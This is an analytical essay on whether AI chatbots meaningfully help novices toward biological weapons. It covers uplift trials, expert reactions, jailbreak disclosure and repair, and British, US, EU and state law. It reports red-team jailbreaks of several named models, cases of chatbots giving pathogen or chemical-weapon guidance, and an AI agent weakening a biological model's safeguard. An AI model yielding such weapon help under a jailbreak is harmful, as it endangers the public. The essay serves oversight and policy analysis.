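The institute gives the odds but not these percentages, although a government would have much more reason to worry about the last row than the first.

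The institute scores the feasibility of protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Automated graders do the scoring, and laboratory staff have carried out some of the AI-written protocols to check the scores. This is a more serious test of accuracy than most, but nothing suggests that anyone applied it to the anthrax answer. It also tests only the document, and a person who wrote a feasible protocol may be unable to carry it out.

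The institute is much less specific about laboratory work itself. It writes that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals.) The institute gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group, so the finding shows that success is possible but doesn't measure how much the AI helped. The link with heavier use is also ambiguous, because diligent people probably both ask more questions and do better work.

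The models also struggled to complete one kind of biological design from start to finish and sometimes put the parts in the wrong order, though they could find the parts needed, a job that can take a specialist weeks. The institute also cautions that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

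### Novices at a desk

A second study of written work found an advantage of similar size. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

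Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or use AI.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Some participants must have ignored good advice or not known how to ask for it. The uplift could therefore grow as people get used to the tools, even if the models stay the same. Nearly 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals seldom held them back in mid-2025.

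But all the tasks were on paper or on a computer, so the study supports the fourth claim only for knowledge and planning. It doesn't show whether a novice could put the result into practice.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its trial was far larger than any earlier public hands-on study, none of which had more than ten participants. One of those earlier studies, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), found no statistically significant difference between novices with and without AI, but with ten people it was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

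Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main skills involved. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and 76 with only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

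Participants had five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no help beyond safety training. They had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

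The researchers had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It surprised nearly everyone:

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

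Four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

This null result doesn't prove that AI made no difference. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled a participant's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73 per cent if AI had tripled the odds.

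The secondary results lean slightly towards AI. On the core task that most people managed, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also tended to get further with tasks they never finished, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in a single analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

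These results differ strikingly from those of the desk studies, even though the models were of roughly the same generation. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. On one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI ordered sooner than the others but were no more likely to order correctly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

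Heavier use of AI also didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could check, which conflicts with the institute's internal studies. The conflict may not mean much, because participants chose how often to consult the AI, and someone who is badly stuck will ask as many questions as someone who is working hard and doing well.

The trial was easier than reality in an important way, because participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain while trying to avoid attention. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In other ways the trial was harder than reality, because it stopped after eight weeks and participants could not study at home. The models were from mid-2025, and a chatbot tested in May 2026 could have been considerably better. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results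 to estimate the worst case. One of the trial's two main funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI companies. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

If the results carry over, a complete beginner who got the anthrax answer would probably fail, as nearly everyone in the trial did with or without AI. The results may not carry over exactly, because the tasks simulated work with a virus, while a bacterium causes anthrax.

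### The study in the May newsletter

Three weeks before the anthrax story, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) discussed what it called a new kind of uplift study. Its writer worries less about a beginner making anthrax in a basement than about a capable person who uses AI agents together with specialised biological software.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that one of them, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a general AI agent to weaken a safety measure in a specialised biological model. The study had one participant and no comparison group, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice. The researchers measured how well the altered model predicted biological data, and its improvement on data held back for testing was not statistically significant. They rate the actual risk from the altered model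 as most likely low, because other public models already do better.

The newsletter presents the study under the heading "Confirmed: coding agents present a major biosecurity risk", and its summary gives the impression that the agent went on to generate new viruses. Righetti and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their work as a proof of concept. The study does point to a gap in the other evidence, because people in the trials of novices asked an AI for advice and then did the work themselves, while in this study the AI did most of the work. The chatbot in the anthrax demonstration reportedly listed materials and steps, which is only advice.

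### Why some experts are alarmed

Many of the people frightened by such answers are specialists who have read them. Readers easily confuse the anthrax demonstration with the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), published at the end of April. The Times' reporters obtained more than a dozen conversations between biosecurity experts and chatbots and showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity.

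David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for its maker before release. The chatbot described how to make a known pathogen harder to treat and how to attack the public with it. Relman was chilled most by its answers to questions "I hadn't thought to ask". If that is typical, it is a reason to expect a chatbot to help an attacker more than a library would, since library readers find only what they know to look for. Relman said the company added some safeguards afterwards, but he thought them insufficient.

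Another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, requested instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. The instructions were not entirely accurate, but the scientist thought they could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies in the conversations "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the material could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. Kuhn said experienced people often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it.

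The companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the ones they reviewed contained only harmless, publicly available information. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the distinction is sound, and the trial by Hong and colleagues supports it.

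The experts' alarm is good evidence that chatbots can produce accurate and dangerous text. It is weaker evidence that the text would help a novice, because a specialist reading instructions fills in missing parts without noticing and may overestimate what a beginner would get from them. The forecasts for the laboratory trial also overestimated this. The experts chose which conversations to share, so the dozen or so that reached the newspaper may be far from typical. The most worrying passages are secret, for good reason, so other scientists can't check them against the published literature.

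*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a position between the two camps. It cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to develop and acquire biological weapons. That would mean models were not yet giving such help when the assessments appeared, but the next generation could.

### Why others doubt it

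Sceptics stress that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill, which nobody acquires by reading. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, made this point to The New York Times by comparing viruses to the finest clocks and asking whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. But he is concerned about what experienced people could do with AI. The sceptics and the alarmed largely share that concern, as does the newsletter's writer. The two sides disagree mainly about novices.

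This point also has the least evidence. The published laboratory trials have tested beginners, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with trained biologists. Trained people can spot errors and already have the manual skills, so even an imperfect answer might be useful to them, but they also need less help. Someone with a few years of training and one missing piece of knowledge may have the most to gain. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases, whose intentions are not publicly known, all had far more training than the students in Boston.

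The second obstacle is getting materials, because a chatbot's answer cannot supply a pathogen or a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues left this step out. The experts in the April investigation reply that materials and laboratory services have become easier to buy, and that a chatbot can help with the logistics. Both points may be true, but no published study has measured how much a chatbot helps a novice get what they need.

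A case from India shows how hard it is to recognise uplift outside a trial. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, based on public reports, the information was already available online. If so, using AI may have done no more than save the doctor time.

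### What past attacks suggest

The New York Times counts a few dozen biological attacks around the world since 1970, all fairly small. Sceptics most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had earlier tried to make biological weapons, including anthrax. It had plenty of money, its own premises and members with scientific training, but its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. If such a group failed, a lone amateur with a list of steps seems unlikely to succeed.

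The same history can support the opposite conclusion. *Securemaxx, a lightweight sequence screening tool for agents*, a research project write-up, says the need for expert knowledge was a barrier for Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and argues that AI is now removing it. On this reading, the cult lacked only the right expertise, which a chatbot might have supplied.

The argument is only partly convincing. Aum Shinrikyo's members could read the scientific literature, and some had studied at good universities, so they did not lack general knowledge. They may have needed someone to tell them what they were doing wrong, and models now outscore the institute's experts on that kind of question. But they may equally have needed years of practice with the particular work, and the Boston trial suggests a chatbot can't replace that.

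Anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory who had worked on anthrax for many years. The suspect died before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one person succeeded where a rich organisation had failed because that person had the experience and a specialised laboratory, and a chatbot would have added little. The case shows that an attack doesn't need a large group, but it isn't a precedent for an amateur working at home.

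### When a small advantage matters

Much of the disagreement is about how the steps of a project combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five steps and that a novice with the internet has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average that Hong and colleagues estimated, the chance per step rises to 70 per cent. The chance of completing the project then rises to 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, which is more than five times as high as without AI.

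If AI doesn't help with one of the steps, such as obtaining the materials, and only one novice in 100 manages it, the chance of completing the project can't rise above 1 per cent, even if AI makes every other step certain. People who fear compounding and people who point to bottlenecks can therefore accept the same trial results and still disagree about the danger. In the Boston trial the advantage didn't compound, since the AI group completed the core sequence no more often than the internet group. But there were only nine successes in total, too few to show compounding reliably.

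The number of people who try also matters. If a chatbot raised each novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, it would make almost no difference to any one of them. It would matter more if the chatbot also persuaded many more people that it was worth trying. None of the trials can measure that effect, because all their participants had agreed to take part, nearly all for pay or credit rather than for a cause.

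The fourth premise is doubtful, on the evidence so far, for someone with no laboratory training. It is more plausible for someone with training, but nobody has measured it properly. A microbiologist could check the accuracy of the anthrax answer in an afternoon and compare it with freely available sources in perhaps a few days. The institute could then publish a one-sentence verdict on each point without revealing the answer itself. Finding out whether a novice could follow the answer would take a laboratory trial, which nobody could responsibly run with anthrax itself.

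### MI5's assessment

Five months after the demonstration, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, publicly raised the same danger. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum said on 13 October that the greatest concern about misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that this had not yet happened. McCallum worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI.

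MI5 has already caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, so some people with violent intentions turn to chatbots. MI5 also sees intelligence that outside researchers don't, and its new AI Threat Assessment Centre draws on the AI Security Institute's expertise, so MI5's statement that the feared outcome has not occurred deserves more weight than a newspaper's failure to find a case.

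Still, a period without attacks is weak evidence about AI's effect, because such attacks are rare. Suppose that attacks of the kind McCallum fears used to happen once every ten years on average. A year without one would then be about 90 per cent likely. If AI had doubled the rate, such a year would still be about 82 per cent likely. It would take many years without an attack to show that AI had made no difference, and the models would have changed several times by then.

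## What happens after a weakness is found

The argument's fifth premise is that the weakness stays open after it is found. Nobody has publicly reported a fix for the weakness in the anthrax demonstration, or a retest to check one. The red team normally shares its results with the companies, so if the chatbot belongs to a company that can still change it, that company probably knows about the weakness. The best guide to what it did next is how companies have handled the institute's other findings.

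### Report, repair, retest

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes. The red team reported its findings privately, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the red team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

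The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some, OpenAI changed how the product was built, because harmful text could pass through parts of it unchecked. In response to others, it corrected how its systems enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. A company can usually fix a missing check completely, much like an ordinary software bug, but it is harder to know when a classifier has had enough training.

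CEPA reported that OpenAI fixed all these weaknesses before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI itself listed the kinds of repair it made but did not say that every report led to one. It also cited the institute's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the red team could still find a universal jailbreak, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off a large number of warnings. Account bans were off during the tests, but an ordinary attacker who caused so many warnings would probably have lost their account.

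The institute's post about this work, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long. It calls the collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic voluntary, says both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' websites for the rest. Most of what the public knows about these repairs therefore comes from the companies that made them.

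### The GPT-5.5 test

In April 2026 the institute couldn't verify at the retest that GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards worked. It had found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards in six hours, and the jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a "configuration issue".

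OpenAI doesn't explain what the issue was. A configuration determines which safeguards run and how strictly, so if one setting is wrong, testers may be attacking a different system from the one customers will use. OpenAI went ahead with the release. In its system card, it mentions no further attempt at a retest and says only that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards".

The card also reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified. That claim covers only those testers' campaigns, not the institute's jailbreak.

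The updates may well have worked, and GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's prepared attacks. But the successor model has since failed in the same field. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood the same prepared attacks. (Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme.)

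### Why repairing one example may not be enough

Ordinary software has a settled routine for handling flaws. Someone who finds one tells the maker privately and keeps quiet, typically for a few months, while the maker prepares a patch, after which both can publish. If the flaw affects several makers, a coordinating body can inform them all, as the American centre CERT/CC has done since 1988. A programmer can often find and replace the faulty lines of code, then rerun the original attack to check that it fails.

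A refusal is trained into the model, so the company can't fix it by replacing a faulty line of code. It can train the model to refuse the prompts in the report, but the same idea in different words may still get an answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that adapting the existing reporting routines to AI is "doomed to fail". It lists the question of who owns a vulnerability among the unsolved problems.

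Suppose an attack method has 1,000 working wordings. The red team reports ten of them, and the company's repair blocks those ten and 890 others. If the red team retests with only its original ten prompts, they all fail and the repair looks complete. If it tries ten of the other wordings at random, the chance that at least one still works is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). A good retest therefore needs new prompts as well as the old ones, and testers who understand why the first attack worked.

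Companies can sometimes fix the general weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that the government testers developed and the company's usual detection missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that jailbreak. The company doesn't say how well the new design resisted similar attacks. In December 2025, the institute reported that it had still broken every system it had tested.

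People disagree about how hard these weaknesses are to fix. Google has argued that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as its reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, because a company can block one class quickly and still face a long series of new ones. Faults that are closer to ordinary software bugs can be much easier to fix. When American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

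If the maker of the anthrax chatbot received a report and controls the system, it has probably blocked the prompts that worked, because doing so is easy and neglecting it would be embarrassing. Whether it also repaired the underlying weakness is unknown. The fifth premise, read strictly as the claim that this particular weakness stays open, is therefore doubtful for a closed chatbot. For an open-weight model, it would be true of every copy already downloaded.

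### Reporting a weakness from outside

The institute at least knows whom to tell when it finds a weakness, but other researchers often don't. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no established policy.

In September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far the routine for disclosing software flaws could help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed new programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic invited outsiders to look for ways past the companies' safeguards. They thought these programmes could reduce the risk in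 much the way that disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are much less satisfied. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers they found with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving biological or chemical weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already repaired, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether a researcher bound by such an agreement may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

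Other companies may not reply at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's company xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response. One possible reason, which legal scholars had raised earlier, is that a written record of a known risk could help people who later sue the company. This is one researcher's experience with one firm, but FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, describes a milder version of the problem, in which companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

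Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them consistently and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at once. After companies had been given a limited time to fix their models, researchers could describe their findings in general terms, without the prompts or the harmful answers. The organisation would also publish how long each company took to make the fixes. FAR.AI might gain influence from such a system, but it would help answer the questions that remain about the anthrax case.

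### Whether to name the chatbot

The argument for withholding the chatbot's name is that publishing it would direct hostile users to a system that repeated attempts had broken. Recent models from different companies can differ tenfold in how long they take to break, so knowing the name of a weak one could save an attacker a good deal of work. The risk is greatest before the company fixes the fault.

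But secrecy means that a school or business can't tell whether the chatbot it uses is the one in which the weakness was found. Legislators can't tell whether one careless company or the whole industry is at fault, and the two cases would call for different laws. Secrecy also prevents outside checks and spares the company public pressure that might speed up a repair.

Other testers have named systems while keeping the method secret. OpenAI's card names GPT-5.5 as the model whose cyber safeguards the institute broke, but doesn't describe the jailbreak. FAR.AI named Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave a cost for breaking them. Neither case quite matches this one, since OpenAI had made updates before it published and FAR.AI's successful attacks were in fields other than biology. Even so, naming a system helps an attacker much less than publishing a working prompt would.

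Withholding the chatbot's name was reasonable in May, but it becomes harder to justify as time passes, because the similar practice in software security has an end date and this arrangement apparently has none. An open-weight model would be an exception, because its name would stay useful to attackers for as long as people used unrepaired copies. Without publishing the name, the institute could say whether the company has repaired the fault and whether anyone has checked. It could also give the name to a parliamentary committee in private.

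### What the institute cannot do

Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, defended government testing in The New York Times. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said, adding that this job belongs to democratic institutions. Unlike a company about to launch a product, a government body has no commercial reason to find the safeguards good enough, and it can draw on secret intelligence about people who want to build weapons.

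The newspaper also reports the critics' main complaint, that the work is not enough. The institute can test a model but can't order a repair, and it keeps many of its results private. In the GPT-5.5 case, it could only report that it had been unable to verify the repair. A regulator with the power to delay a release could have told OpenAI to wait until the institute had a version it could test properly.

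*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the UK AI Security Institute's work invaluable but stresses that it depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to let the institute see new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment of a model's safety differs from their own.

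Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The need for weeks of talks, some of them at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King, suggests that this access was not secure.

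Dependence on goodwill may also affect what the institute publishes, because it needs companies' permission to test their next models and so has a reason to be tactful about earlier ones. There is no evidence that this influenced the anthrax story, and the institute does publicise its successes, but it usually doesn't say which system broke or how. The institute also has personal links to the industry. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold that stake after joining. Some of its staff used to work for OpenAI and Google. Such links are hard to avoid, because few people elsewhere have the necessary skills.

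### New powers in Britain

Since May the British government has moved towards giving itself legal powers over AI, though mostly for cybersecurity. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes these powers as a kill switch.

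On the day of Narayan's statement, the government promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but the law at the time did not require them to follow this advice.

A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and energy supplies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent a repetition, with detailed rules and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more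 broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could fall under the bill because a power company or data centre used its model.

Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause. Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them if it becomes a difficult market. Research cited by Smith found that, with the United States as the baseline, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The higher EU figure fits the argument, but Britain had no law specifically for the most advanced AI, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain the 7 per cent.

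Even on Smith's reading, the amendment is about the security of essential services, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that explains anthrax to a member of the public. A month after the government proposed it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would matter most for open-weight models. Any such law would have to deal with developers beyond Britain's jurisdiction, since most of the leading ones are based in the United States and China.

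### What the law requires elsewhere

Other governments have gone further, but their reporting rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. If a red team gets a chatbot to answer a question about anthrax and tells the company, most of these rules don't require the company to report the finding, because no one has been hurt yet.

The American federal framework dates from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, nine days after the anthrax story. According to *Five Things*, developers may give government agencies 30 days to review a new model before its release. The review is voluntary and classified, focuses on cybersecurity, and does not cover biology. That same week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for a law against biological weapons. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers,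 but would place no duty on chatbot makers.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a jailbreak that only testers have used would not normally count. But the duty to reduce risks applies before any harm occurs, and a company that knowingly left such a weakness open could breach it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model.

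California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Misuse counts as such an incident only if a catastrophic risk has resulted in harm, so a red team's finding would not qualify. The law does not generally require developers to repair a weakness, but a company that promised repairs in its framework and didn't make them would be breaking the law.

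New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028. An auditor might notice that a company had ignored a red team's report, which under the other state laws would be discovered largely by chance or through whistleblowers.

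| Rules | Must the company report a weakness like this one? | Must it repair the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | No |
| US federal framework | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Not as a serious incident, unless harm followed | Yes, for the most powerful models, under the general duty to reduce risks |
| California | No, unless harm followed | Only if its own framework promises it |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably not, unless harm followed | Probably only if its own framework promises it |
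| Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not, unless harm followed | Probably as in New York, with yearly audits from 2028 |

The most forceful government response to a jailbreak so far came through export controls, not any of these rules. The US government used them in June to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a reportedly narrow cyber jailbreak, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains. Anthropic has since opened a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can discuss it publicly once both sides agree on the timing. Its programme for jailbreaks involving biological weapons is closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because the risk from biology is no smaller.
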